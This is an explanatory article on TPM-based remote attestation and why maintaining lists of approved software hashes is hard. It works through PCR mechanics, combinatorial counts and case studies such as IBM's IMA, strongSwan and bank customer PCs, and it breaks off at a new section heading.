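# Keeping approved hashes for attestation: the failure on PCs and the case of AI software stacks

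## What does hash-based attestation prove, and what must the verifier already know?

In remote attestation, a computer sends another party a signed report of the software it has loaded. The report usually identifies each piece of software by a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the software's exact bytes, and the recipient compares those hashes with ones it already accepts. A bank can use attestation to refuse transactions with a compromised machine, and a company can use it to keep unpatched laptops off its network. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote specifications for PCs in the early 2000s around the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. Processor makers have since built similar functions into server chips, and firms now use them on rented machines that run AI models.

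The cryptography can establish that a report is genuine, but not which hashes the verifier (the party or service that judges the report) should accept. For that, the verifier needs a list of approved hashes, which older texts call a "whitelist". Whether anyone can maintain such a list depends on how many hashes it holds, how fast they change and who is entitled to approve them. In their tutorial slides *Remote Attestation*, Asokan and Paverd call maintaining this list the main challenge for TPM attestation.

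### From power-on to a signed report

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct an input that yields a chosen SHA-256 hash, or to find two inputs that share one. A hash can therefore identify a file. Attestation engineers use "measurement" to mean a hash of code or configuration taken before the computer uses it.

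When a PC starts, its firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM chip before handing over control. A tampered kernel can falsify anything it reports later, but its own hash reached the TPM before it started running.

Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. On a PC, this code is a small part of the firmware, and the specifications call it the root of trust for measurement. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, states that the verifier must assume the first measurement is correct. If an attacker subverts the code that takes it, none of the later measurements can be trusted, and the TPM offers no protection because that code sits outside the chip.

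The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, and each has room for a single hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the chip joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the result and stores it in the old value's place:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

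For three components with measurements m1, m2 and m3, and a register that starts at zero, the final value is H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3), where H is the hash function and || means "followed by".

A toy hash shows that the final register value depends on the order of the measurements. Let every value be a two-digit number, let || join two of them side by side, and let H be the remainder after division by 97. Each measurement changes the register to H(old value || measurement). Suppose the firmware measures 31, the boot loader 58 and the kernel 12. The register starts at 00 and goes to 31 (the remainder of 0031), then 54 (from 3158), then 77 (from 5412). If the kernel were measured before the boot loader, the register would go from 31 to 8 and end at 82.

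Nobody can recover the components from the 77 either. There are a million sequences of three two-digit measurements and only 97 possible results, so on average about 10,300 sequences produce each value. The toy function is useless for security, because an attacker with a bad boot loader could easily pick a kernel number that brings the register back to 77. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. With either function, a verifier can interpret a final value only by guessing a sequence, computing its result and checking whether the two match.

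Malware that gains control late in the boot can therefore extend a register further, but it cannot remove its own measurement. The registers that record the boot reset only when the machine restarts. A final PCR value combines all the measurements that went into it, so the computer also keeps an event log that lists them individually, in order, and notes what each belongs to. One register may combine dozens or even thousands of measurements. Manufacturers spread measurements over several registers so that an update to one class of software leaves the values for other classes unchanged. By convention, most even-numbered PCRs cover code, and the odd-numbered ones cover the matching configuration.

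On request, the TPM signs the current PCR values with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed structure is called a quote. The TPM only records and reports these values and does not prevent a bad kernel from starting. Whoever receives the quote must judge whether the values are acceptable.

### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published it as RFC 9334. In one of its use cases, a manufacturer's devices contain a valuable machine-learning model. The manufacturer keeps the model encrypted and releases the key only to a device in an acceptable state. The device is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and passes a result to the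 relying party, which acts on it. In this case, the relying party is the service that holds the key.

The verifier depends on two outside sources. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attester's signing and measuring functions work correctly. A reference value provider supplies the hashes of known software, which are called reference values. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and the verifier and relying party often share a machine. The roles are still worth separating because the relying party, which has something at stake, seldom knows which hashes are good. The IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026), a draft format for reference values, is based on the premise that not every relying party can be expected to appraise evidence for itself.

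### The verifier's checks

The verifier first checks the signature on the quote and the certificate of the key that made it. The certificate must lead back to a manufacturer the verifier trusts, because a key generated in ordinary software would prove nothing about any chip. Fedorkow and colleagues, who write about routers and switches, require two keys in each device, one to prove the device's identity and one to sign quotes. If a single general-purpose key did both, malware could give the TPM an invented set of PCR values and get a valid signature on it. The certificates for both keys carry the same serial number, which prevents a compromised router from passing off a healthy router's quote as its own. PC owners have more reason than network operators to object to a permanent identity. *Attestation in Trusted Computing* (Lee-Thorp, 2010) describes the alternative for them, in which a separate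 authority certifies that an attestation key belongs to some genuine TPM.

A quote recorded last month still has a valid signature, so the verifier must also check freshness. It sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the TPM includes the nonce in the data it signs. If the right nonce comes back, the TPM signed the data after the request arrived. But the nonce does not date the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that this method cannot distinguish when a claim was created from when the attester collected it. For example, a server that has run for three months will put a fresh signature on measurements that are three months old.

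Next the verifier replays the event log. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order and compares the result with the signed PCR value. The log needs no signature because the result will differ if malware has deleted an entry, altered a hash or swapped two lines. In the toy example, a log that listed the boot loader as 59 would produce 80 instead of the 77 in the quote. This check protects only the hashes, so the verifier should treat the descriptive notes beside them as hints.

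The verifier now has an authentic list of what the machine loaded, but can't yet tell whether that software is trustworthy. A computer with a malicious boot loader could have passed every check so far, with a valid signature, the right nonce and a consistent log. Tricca's *Reference Integrity Measurements & Grub2* uses "verification" for establishing the integrity of the evidence, and says that "alone it doesn't provide much". Deciding whether to trust the system is a separate step, which he calls "appraisal".

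The verifier appraises the log by comparing each entry with reference values and classifying it as known good, known bad or unknown. Unknown entries are the problem, because a hash missing from the list may belong to malware, a new security update or a driver that nobody has catalogued, and the verifier cannot tell which from the hash.

Early in the boot, the firmware, boot loader and kernel each run once in a fixed sequence, so a supplier can publish the one PCR value that a given release should produce. The verifier can check the reported value against it and skip the log. Once the operating system is running, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can measure programs and other files as they load. Programs start in a different order from one boot to the next, so the register that receives those measurements may never hold the same value twice, even on a healthy machine. The verifier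 then has to check the log entry by entry, with a reference value for every component that matters to it.

Policy determines which components those are. For example, an entry may show that a machine started from a removable drive, which one administrator will treat as a security violation and another as an authorised repair. Fedorkow and colleagues require every verifier to have an appraisal policy but do not specify what it must contain.

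### Where reference values come from

A supplier can publish its hashes in a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed file that describes a software release and lists the expected measurement of each part. The verifier may get the file from the manufacturer, a third party or the device being checked. If the file comes from the device, the supplier's signature lets the verifier detect any changes to it. Owners can also measure a system they believe to be clean and use the results as the expected values. When two sources disagree, the verifier has to decide which it trusts more.

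To produce a manifest, the supplier must hash each component exactly as the booting machine will. Tricca tried to compute the reference values for GRUB 2, a boot loader common on Linux, while building it, without relying on an event log. An ordinary SHA-256 of the file was enough for GRUB's loadable modules. The main executable needed a special tool, which he made by cutting down a program for signing such files. He left GRUB's configuration file aside as a hard problem.

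This is easiest where one company ships all the software as a package, as router manufacturers do. In *Network Device Attestation Workflow*, an early draft of the router procedure, Fedorkow and Fitzgerald-McKay (2019) called software variability "nearly intractable" on PCs and servers, whose users keep customising them and adding applications.

### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud customers rent virtual machines on hardware they don't control. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the memory from being read or altered by the cloud operator. The processor also does work that the TPM does on a PC. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature can be traced to the manufacturer's root of trust (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

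The launch measurement covers the initial contents of the VM's memory. Often that is little more than virtual firmware, which then loads a kernel from disk. In that case, a verifier that checks only the launch measurement learns nothing about the kernel. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) therefore has four more registers, which software inside the VM extends as it runs, by the same rule as a PCR. AMD's SEV-SNP reports a launch measurement but has no such registers, so operators who want later measurements commonly add a virtual TPM inside the protected VM. In both designs, the later entries are only as reliable as the earlier software that made them, so the verifier has to accept the firmware's hash before it can rely on the kernel's. A GPU attached to the VM produces a separate report.

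### What a match does not show

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded bytes on the approved list, but not that those bytes are free of flaws. A kernel's hash does not change when someone discovers a vulnerability in it, so the kernel keeps passing until someone withdraws its reference value. The supplier's signature on a manifest does not solve this, because an attacker inside the build process can have malicious code hashed and signed along with the rest. Tricca adds that a verifier can identify a closed-source binary, but its trust in that binary remains implicit.

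The hash function can also fail. TPM 1.2, the older version of the chip, uses SHA-1, for which researchers have found collisions (pairs of different inputs with the same hash). An attacker who could prepare a harmless component and a harmful one with the same hash might get the first approved and install the second. For this reason, Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256.

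The largest gap in hash-based attestation is that it can miss attacks on software that has already loaded. In a return-oriented programming attack, the attacker exploits a flaw to overwrite return addresses in memory, and the processor then executes fragments of the legitimate program in an order the attacker chooses. No new file loads, so no stage takes a measurement, and the next quote still matches the reference values. Lee-Thorp concluded that attestation, applied straightforwardly to a running system, gives inadequate assurance.

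Researchers have tried to measure execution itself. Asokan and Paverd describe one such system, C-FLAT, which hashes the path a program takes through its branches, using a rule much like the PCR's. The verifier can then compare the result with a database of legitimate paths. Every extra pass through a loop would give a new hash, so C-FLAT hashes loops separately and reports how often each ran. The prototype handled a single-purpose program on a Raspberry Pi 2, a hobbyist's computer. Even for routers, Fedorkow and colleagues defer continuous attestation of running memory to later work.

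## How many approved hashes does a fleet of PCs need?

The length of an approved list depends on both what the machines run and what the verifier compares. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 blog post from Unmitigated Risk, gives a small example. A company's PCs run three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three initial RAM disks (initrds), which are small temporary file systems that the kernel uses before it can reach the main disk. If any version of one component can occur with any version of the others, a single hardware model can start in 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 ways. Five models, each with its own three firmware versions, can start in 360 ways.

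The verifier needs all 360 reference values only if it compares one hash that covers the whole boot. That hash is a composite value, meaning it depends on several components. The TPM computes a composite value for every quote by hashing the selected registers together before it signs, as Lee-Thorp describes. A verifier could check only that value against a list of acceptable ones.

The verifier could also go through the event log and compare component values, the hashes of single components. One model then needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 reference values. Five models that differ only in firmware need 24, made up of fifteen firmware hashes and nine values shared by all five.

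For n components with v1, v2, … vn accepted versions, the two counts are:

composite values = v1 × v2 × … × vn

component values = v1 + v2 + … + vn

The gap between the number of composite values and the number of component values grows quickly as components are added. With ten components and two accepted versions of each, a fleet needs 1,024 composite values or 20 component values. With eleven components, it needs 2,048 or 22.

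The shorter list is less precise because its 12 entries allow all 72 combinations, including any that nobody has tested. If one kernel is unsafe with one old firmware version, the verifier needs an extra rule to reject that pair, whereas a list of composite values can omit it.

The product is a maximum, which a fleet reaches only if its components change independently. An operator who installs only five complete, tested configurations needs five composite values. In its *Quick start for guarded fabric deployment*, a guide for servers that run protected virtual machines, Microsoft asks for a single baseline of boot measurements if all the servers are identical, and otherwise for one per class of hardware. Few PC fleets stay that uniform. Lee-Thorp blamed frequent patches and upgrades for a "combinatorial explosion" of configurations, even within one suite of software. In *Designing Trustworthy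 Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn that one opaque value for the whole system becomes unmanageable when people update its components separately.

### Comparing one register at a time

Many verifiers work between these extremes and compare each PCR separately. The numbers of component versions then multiply only when the components share a register. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a reference by Linux developers, lists what is measured into each PCR. Firmware code goes into PCR 0 and the boot loader into PCR 4. GRUB measures every file it reads into PCR 9, so the kernel and the initrd share that register.

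In the example, PCR 0 has three acceptable values, PCR 4 has two and PCR 9 has 4 × 3 = 12, so the verifier needs 17 reference values for one model. For five models it needs 29, because only PCR 0 differs between models.

The saving depends on which PCR the boot software uses for each measurement. GRUB also measures its configuration file into PCR 9, so two versions of that file would double the 12 values for PCR 9 to 24. If the firmware starts the kernel directly as a program, the kernel's hash also enters PCR 4.

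Intel's verification software for data centres combines the two methods. It stores the expected values for the firmware and the operating system separately, so that administrators can approve versions of each "rather than entire host configurations", as Intel's *Platform Integrity Attestation* puts it. On Red Hat servers it compares PCR 0 with one fixed value. PCR 17 holds a separate chain of measurements for the launch of the operating system. The sample data in Intel's *Flavor Management* shows twelve measurements in that register, ten for the platform and its launch software, one for the kernel and one for the initrd. A list of final values for PCR 17 would need an entry for every combination of platform, kernel and initrd. The software avoids this by checking the platform's entries in the log one by one and using host-specific values for the kernel and initrd.

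### Order, settings and serial numbers

The example so far assumes that the same software always produces the same measurements in the same order. If five drivers can start in any order, their measurements have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible sequences, each with its own final PCR value. Ten drivers have more than 3.6 million. A list of component values needs no extra entries, because each driver has the same hash wherever it appears in the log.

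Sources differ on how early in the boot the order starts to vary. Fedorkow and colleagues treat everything up to the kernel as a fixed sequence, but they write about routers. Unmitigated Risk reports that the order in which drivers start and the order in which the firmware probes attached devices can vary between boots of identical machines, but the post does not measure how often. The order in which a PC tries its boot devices can also change the result, because the firmware records boot attempts in PCR 4, according to *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of TianoCore's widely used firmware project. A PC that tries the network before its disk can therefore report a different value from one that goes straight to the disk, even though both end up running the same system.

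Other measurements differ because they describe a particular machine. PCR 1 typically includes the serial number. PCR 5 covers the partition table and changes whenever someone adds or resizes a partition. On some Linux systems, PCR 15 holds the machine's ID and the identifiers of its file systems. Developers can remove some of this variation. For example, the firmware's description of the hardware has a field for what woke the machine, and the Linux boot program systemd-stub sets that field to zero before hashing the description. Otherwise a PC woken over the network would have a different measurement from one switched on by hand.

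Serial numbers and machine IDs are supposed to differ between machines, so each machine needs its own reference value for them. If the example fleet has 1,000 machines and the verifier checks one such value on each, a component list grows from 24 entries to 1,024. A list of composite values for the whole boot grows to 72,000, because each machine can start in 72 ways and no two machines produce the same composite value. The verifier can skip the registers that hold machine-specific data, but then it can't check anything else they record.

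Some products keep values for each machine. Intel's software requires a host-specific set for every Red Hat or VMware server, and Intel advises administrators to import it from that server. Microsoft's *Authorize guarded hosts using TPM-based attestation* calls for an identifier from each host's TPM, along with a boot baseline for each class of hardware and a separate list of permitted code. The identifier shows which machine is reporting and stays the same through software updates, so it adds one value per machine without multiplying the others.

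Boot parameters are harder, because even a list of components can't cover them all. GRUB measures its commands and the kernel's command line into PCR 8. The command line is free text in which an administrator can switch on a debugging option or turn off a security feature. Ten independent on-off options allow 1,024 command lines, and options that take a number or a name allow far more. Unmitigated Risk calls the count "effectively unbounded". The verifier has to accept only a few exact command lines or apply a rule to the logged text. Intel's *tpm log* similarly suggests checking the log for whether Secure Boot is on, without requiring a fixed value for PCR 7.

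A fleet can need twice as many approved hashes if its TPMs use different hash functions. The same kernel has one hash under SHA-256 and another under SHA-384, and some TPMs offer only one of the two. Intel tells administrators of mixed fleets to keep two sets of values for the same operating system version.

### New releases and old versions

An approved list is out of date as soon as a supplier releases an update. If the components have r1, r2, … rn releases a year, the number of new component values is their sum:

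new component values per year = r1 + r2 + … + rn

Suppose each hardware model gets four firmware releases a year, and the whole fleet shares one new boot loader, twelve new kernels and six new initrds a year. A fleet with one model then needs 4 + 1 + 12 + 6 = 23 new approved hashes a year. A fleet with five models needs 5 × 4 + 1 + 12 + 6 = 39, because each model has its own firmware but all models share the other components.

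New composite values appear much faster, because each new version of a component can occur with every accepted version of the others. One new kernel can run with fifteen firmware versions across five models, two boot loaders and three initrds, which makes 90 new values. The table gives the yearly totals if the number of accepted versions stays the same as in the original example. Its last column shows how many values the operator must delete to withdraw one kernel.

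| What the verifier compares | New values a year, one model | New values a year, five models | Deletions for one kernel, five models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hash for the whole boot | 492 | 2,460 | 90 |
| Each register | 65 | 81 | 3 |
| Each component | 23 | 39 | 1 |

The number of accepted versions depends on how long the operator keeps approving old ones. If a component has r releases a year and each stays approved for a window of W years, the list holds about r × W versions of it. Twelve kernel releases a year and a four-month window give the four kernels in the example. The other counts correspond to windows of nine months for firmware, two years for the boot loader and six months for the initrd. Doubling all four windows doubles the component list for one model from 12 to 24, but raises the number of composite values sixteenfold, from 72 to 1,152.

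An operator has to keep both the old and new hashes approved for some time during an update. Administrators update a large fleet in stages, and a PC that has installed a new kernel keeps reporting the old kernel's hash until it restarts. If the operator deletes the old hash on the day of the release, nearly every healthy machine fails attestation. The machines that update first also fail if the operator adds the new hash late.

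Intel's procedure deals with this in three steps. The administrator adds values for the new version, upgrades the hosts and then, optionally, deletes the values for the old version. Once the old values are deleted, any host that missed the upgrade shows as untrusted, so the administrator can find it. The new values can come from a sample host that already has the update. There is often little alternative for firmware, because the log may identify a block of firmware only by its memory address and size, and Unmitigated Risk says that most manufacturers do not publish reference values. But if malware had already infected the sample host when the values were taken, the administrator would approve the malware along with the update.

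When an old kernel has a security flaw, the longer its hash stays on the list, the longer an attacker who controls a PC can reinstall that kernel and still pass attestation. Deleting the hash prevents this, but it also locks out legitimate users for the few days it takes them to restart on the fixed version. Even after the deletion, a service may rely on a favourable report it already holds until that report expires. Intel's reports are valid for 90 minutes by default.

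A list of composite values is also most awkward during withdrawal. The operator can find the 90 values to remove only if they have recorded which components went into each of the 360.

A list of forbidden hashes would be shorter, but it gives little protection by itself. Lee-Thorp pointed out that an attacker can alter a program until its hash is no longer on the list, and changing a single byte is enough. A record of withdrawn hashes is still useful alongside the approved list, because it lets the verifier distinguish a PC that is only missing updates from one running unknown software.

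Approvals would be simpler to withdraw if verifiers checked version numbers instead of hashes. The IETF's *Intel profile* (2025), a draft extension to the standard format for reference values, allows a reference value to be a range or a set instead of one exact value. A verifier could then accept every firmware version from 7 upwards and withdraw version 7 by raising the minimum to 8. A range cannot work for hashes, because the hashes of successive releases are unrelated. Checking version numbers also requires the verifier to trust the code that reports them.

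The combinatorial problem therefore comes from comparing composite values, and a verifier can avoid it by reading the log entry by entry. Somebody must still obtain, approve and eventually withdraw a hash for every release. At 39 values a year, one administrator could do this by hand, but a PC measures far more than four components. *PCR Boot Events*, from the documentation of the open-source VPN program strongSwan, shows 136 measured entries for the boot of one Ubuntu machine. Many of those rarely change, but Linux can go on to measure thousands of files once it is running. If 2,000 files each changed once a year, the list would need 2,000 new values a year, even if the verifier checked each entry separately.

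## What happened when organisations tried to keep the lists?

In 2004, researchers at IBM modified Linux to measure every program it ran, and the logs were shorter than they had expected. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) described the system, usually called IMA, in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, and it joined the standard Linux kernel in 2009. The specifications of the time covered the boot only as far as the boot loader. IMA went further, hashing each kernel module, program and shared library (a file of code that several programs use) before it ran. The researchers also altered bash, the Linux command shell, to measure scripts before interpreting them.

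Sailer and colleagues called the task of identifying all the running software "surprisingly tractable". One author's workstation, used for writing the paper, compiling programs and browsing the web, accumulated no more than 500 log entries, and a typical web server about 250. Elsewhere they report 500 to 600 entries for a Red Hat 9 desktop after about a week, including 60 to 100 for scripts and other files that bash had read.

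The logs stay short because IMA adds an entry only for a hash it has not recorded since the last restart, so opening the same browser fifty times adds nothing after the first. In more than 99.9% of cases, IMA had already measured the file and it had not changed. Hashing whole files also helps. Terra, another research system of the period, hashed blocks of the disk and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte virtual disk, or roughly a million hashes at 20 bytes each. When one changed, it was hard to tell what the change meant.

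To test IMA, Sailer and colleagues attacked one of their own machines with a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder. The rootkit replaced syslogd, the program that records system messages. The genuine syslogd was entry 110 in the log, and the replacement appeared as entry 525 with a different hash. A verifier with the right reference value would have caught the change, but an ordinary update to syslogd would also have produced a new entry with an unfamiliar hash. The researchers expected the verifier itself to hash each program update, add the result to its list and mark old versions with known flaws as distrusted. They assumed that such a list, or a trusted party to sign the entries, would exist. In their experiments, they did not estimate how much work it would take to maintain the list.

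### From one machine to many

The verifier has to look up 500 hashes to check a log with 500 entries. Its approved list must be longer, because it needs a reference value for every acceptable file that a machine might run.

If 100 identical workstations each load 500 files, the verifier needs 500 reference values. If they instead share 400 files and each loads another 100 that no other machine has, the verifier needs 400 + 100 × 100 = 10,400. If every file gets one new version a year and the verifier keeps five years' worth, the list grows to 52,000. Each workstation's log still has only about 500 entries, so it looks as manageable as IBM's.

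Sailer and colleagues also limited their conclusion to machines on which nobody develops software. A programmer creates a new hash each time they recompile a program and run it. The researchers warned that frequent changes to executable files could make even one machine's log too long to handle. They suggested a maximum log length. A machine that exceeded it would fail attestation because its log would no longer match the signed register.

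### strongSwan's reference database

In 2012, the developers of strongSwan used IMA to decide which Linux computers could join a company network. In *The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture and TPM-Based Network Endpoint Assessment*, Steffen described a server that collects a computer's log and compares it with a database of file hashes. Depending on the result, the server admits the computer or confines it to a separate network where it can only install updates.

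The test computer ran Ubuntu 12.04. By the time its user had logged in and the strongSwan client had started, it had loaded 1,247 files, including about 700 shared libraries. The database typically needed about 10,000 files for each version of a Linux distribution, about eight times as many.

The database's size caused little trouble. It took up about 2 megabytes, and a script of about 200 commands filled it automatically from a clean installation. The server reached its decision in less than 20 seconds. Matching hashes to files took more care. IMA combined each file's hash with its name before extending the register, so identical files with different names produced different values. Firefox and Thunderbird also shipped their own versions of some system libraries, with the same names but different contents. Steffen had to add those versions to the database to avoid false alarms.

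Updates were a heavier burden. Steffen wrote that most distributions issued security patches and bug fixes "every other day". The developers rebuilt the database from scratch at each update. This removed the old hashes and kept the list from growing, but a computer without the latest patches lost access to the main network until it had installed them. Steffen suggested that the database might later keep the hashes of older files that posed no immediate threat, which would give users more time to update but make the list grow.

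Of the 1,247 files, 1,177 matched the database. The other 70 were not system files, and the database had no entry for their names. The server ignored them and admitted the computer. This policy catches an altered system file, because its name is in the database but its hash doesn't match. However, it would ignore a malicious program with a new name. Rejecting every unknown file would have shut out the test computer.

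Steffen handled firmware differently, because its measurements varied from one computer to another. The server recorded each computer's firmware measurements (126 on the test computer) during an initial learning phase and expected the same values afterwards. An administrator first had to register the computer's TPM key. Otherwise, a user or a rootkit could have changed the firmware, obtained a new key and enrolled the altered values as if they came from a new machine. As with Intel's sample hosts, the computer had to be clean when the server recorded its values.

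### A list of two files

OpenAttestation, another open-source system for checking TPM reports, needed a much shorter list because it checked much less. A participant on a Fedora mailing list asked how it would cope with the Linux distribution's frequent updates. Gang Wei of Intel replied that it covered only the kernel and the initial RAM disk. Whenever either changed, someone had to update the "known good value" on the server.

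Bill accepted this for the feature itself, but said it did not give him much confidence in the operating system the kernel would then start. A kernel and a RAM disk are two files, compared with the 10,000 in strongSwan's database. An administrator can keep up with two files, but checking only those leaves out the programs that handle passwords, documents and network traffic.

### Web servers and bank customers

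Maintaining a list is easier for an organisation that controls the machines. Critics had called attestation impractical because of the work needed to list acceptable software. In *On the Feasibility of Remote Attestation for Web Services*, Lyle and Martin (2009) set out to measure that work and argued that attestation "may not be too fragile a technology" for web services.

Two years later, Lyle and Martin co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper about customers' PCs. Huh, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Achieving Attestation with Less Effort*, considered a bank that wants to check a customer's PC before allowing internet banking. They wrote that people had not been able to make remote attestation "work properly", and judged it infeasible for the bank to know every acceptable configuration.

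The two conclusions are compatible because the operator of a web service chooses the software on its servers, while a bank doesn't choose the software on its customers' PCs. The operator can add an update's hash to the list before installing the update. A bank may learn of a new patch only when a customer's PC reports an unfamiliar hash. IBM's web server also loaded about half as many files as its workstation.

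The bank would have to cover Windows, Linux and Mac OS X, and a very large number of antivirus programs and firewalls. It would have to include old versions, because many customers are slow to update, and it might also need hashes of important configuration files. Somebody would have to keep finding new configurations and deciding whether they were safe. Huh and colleagues concluded that no service provider would pay for this just to improve security.

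A bank could shorten the list by telling customers what software to run. South Korean banks had similarly required customers to install particular antivirus, firewall and keystroke-encryption programs. These were typically ActiveX plug-ins, which worked only in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so customers also had to use Windows. Huh and colleagues expected that most people would not accept such restrictions on their own PCs and that some would change banks. They added that attackers could learn from a prescribed configuration exactly which software to search for flaws.

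Huh and colleagues proposed that each customer keep the long list instead. A small program on the PC would check the machine against that list and report the result to the bank. The processor can start such a program in a protected environment and record its hash in freshly reset PCRs, even if the rest of the PC is untrustworthy. The bank would then need reference values only for this program and the code that launches it. The bank could also set conditions for the customer's list, such as an update within the past month or a signature from a named security company. The work of compiling the long list would fall to customers, software vendors and security companies instead of the bank.

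### Updates that lock the owner out

An outdated reference value can also cause trouble when no outside verifier is involved. A TPM can seal a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, so that the chip releases it only if chosen PCRs hold particular values. This works like an approved list with one entry. If an update changes a component that contributes to one of those PCRs, the next start produces a different value and the chip does not release the key. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can therefore require a recovery key after a firmware update. An owner who has lost the recovery key cannot read the disk, even though nobody has tampered with the PC.

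Linux developers met a related problem with the Extended Verification Module (EVM), which uses a secret key to detect changes made to files while the system is off. *A Simple Protocol for Remote Attestation of System Integrity* (Sassu, 2018) explains that the TPM sealed this key but could not tie it to the state of the running operating system, because IMA's register has no predictable value. As a result, the key remained usable even when the system's other protections were off.

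Sassu, who worked at Huawei, proposed a way to make the register's value predictable. Before any programs started, the kernel would load and measure lists of known file hashes. IMA would log only files that were not on the lists. A healthy machine would report the same value whatever order its programs started in, and a verifier would need to recognise only the hashes of the lists. Sassu released packages of his software for Fedora 27 and openSUSE Leap 42.3. Someone would still have to produce a new list whenever the distribution changed its files.

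Sassu's lists could not cover files that change in normal use, such as logs and settings. He proposed to control which programs could write to those files, and to trust the files if the programs were trustworthy. An administrator would then have to work out which programs belong in the trusted group. Fedora's general access policy has about 100,000 rules that allow access, and Sassu estimated that a running system uses only about 2.5% of them. His software would therefore watch a particular machine to learn which rules it needed.

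Owners can avoid being locked out by sealing a secret to a signing key, so that the chip accepts any register values the key's holder has signed. Unmitigated Risk recommends this for fleets whose security team controls the updates. The team has to sign the new values whenever an update changes them.

### The missing public registry

Sassu wrote in 2018 that reference measurements and services for checking them "are not available". In April 2026, Unmitigated Risk likewise stated that there is no public database of known-good TPM measurements and never has been. Other fields of computer security have shared records. Anyone can look up a suspicious file's hash on VirusTotal, and a common database covers the authorities that issue website certificates. An organisation that uses TPM attestation usually has to build its own list, even if thousands of others have already measured the same models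 of computer.

Many verifiers have stopped comparing whole PCR values. The post quotes the developers of Keylime, an open-source attestation system, as saying that this method is "only useful when the boot chain does not change often". According to Unmitigated Risk, the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft instead check properties recorded in the event log. They can check whether Secure Boot is on or whether a trusted key signed the kernel. A new kernel with an accepted signature can then pass without a new reference value.

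The log is less helpful for firmware. Intel discloses some of the methods behind its Boot Guard measurements only under non-disclosure agreements, and Dell adds configuration data to PCR 6 in undocumented formats. An outsider may therefore be unable to calculate the expected hash even with the firmware file. The post calls for signed reference values from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel for firmware, and from Red Hat, Canonical and SUSE for Linux. It reports that no infrastructure for providing these values existed at scale as of April 2026.

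Some suppliers do publish reference values. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes the values NVIDIA releases with each software and firmware version of its networking systems. They come in CoMID, a standard format that verification software can read. NVIDIA includes only the PCR values that stay the same across different units and configurations, so customers who want to check the other registers have to find those values elsewhere.

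NVIDIA's values show that a manufacturer can publish this information as a routine part of a release. They are not a general public registry, because they cover one company's products and only some of the registers. Networking equipment is also an easier case than a PC. strongSwan came closer to a shared database in 2012, when its public release included sample hashes for eight versions of Linux distributions. However, the sample for one Ubuntu version contained only five hashes, and a full database would need roughly 10,000, so this was not a general registry either.

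### Too complex, or not worth publishing?

Explanations for the missing lists differ. Huh and colleagues wrote that modern operating systems and software "are too complex and change too much". Unmitigated Risk points out that standard formats for reference values already exist and that PC manufacturers have no obligation to use them. On this view, the lists are missing because suppliers have too little reason to publish and coordinate. The standard by Fedorkow and colleagues requires suppliers to publish signed reference values, but it covers routers and switches, not PCs.

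The figures from strongSwan support the argument about incentives for most of the software on a Linux machine. Steffen's database matched 1,177 of the files the test computer had loaded, or 94%. If one VPN project could generate 10,000 hashes with a script, the company that builds the files could presumably publish their hashes with each update. But it would have to do the work, while most of the benefit would go to verifiers who pay it nothing.

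The same argument applies to firmware. A manufacturer knows what code is in each release and how the machine measures that code, and it can choose whether to disclose the method. The exceptions are registers that hold machine-specific data, which is presumably why NVIDIA leaves them out.

Incentives are a weaker explanation for the 70 unmatched files, because Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, cannot list a customer's own scripts or a program that an employee compiled that morning. Suppliers of other programs could publish their own hashes, but the verifier would first have to identify them and decide whether to trust them. If the verifier's policy rejects unknown files, it needs an approved hash for every one of these files.

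A complete registry would spare a verifier such as a bank from collecting hashes, but the bank would still have to decide which old kernels to accept and for how long. Making those decisions is also part of the work that Huh and colleagues thought no service provider would fund.

Unmitigated Risk is optimistic because website certificates once had similar problems. Browser makers and certificate authorities eventually agreed on common rules and public records, although cooperation had looked unlikely. But browser makers had strong leverage because they could reject certificates from an authority that did not cooperate. A company that rejected every PC whose manufacturer published no reference values would mostly be locking out its own staff.

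## Can a verifier accept a signer or a property instead of a hash?

Suppose a Linux supplier discovers a security flaw in kernel A and releases kernel B to fix it. A verifier that keeps a list of hashes has to add B's hash and eventually delete A's. Researchers have looked for something the verifier could check instead that would stay the same through such an update, such as a property that both kernels are supposed to have, the way a program behaves, or the key of the company that signed the kernel. Somebody still has to decide that B is acceptable and that A no longer is. The methods differ mainly in who decides and how the verifier finds out.

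### Certifying a property

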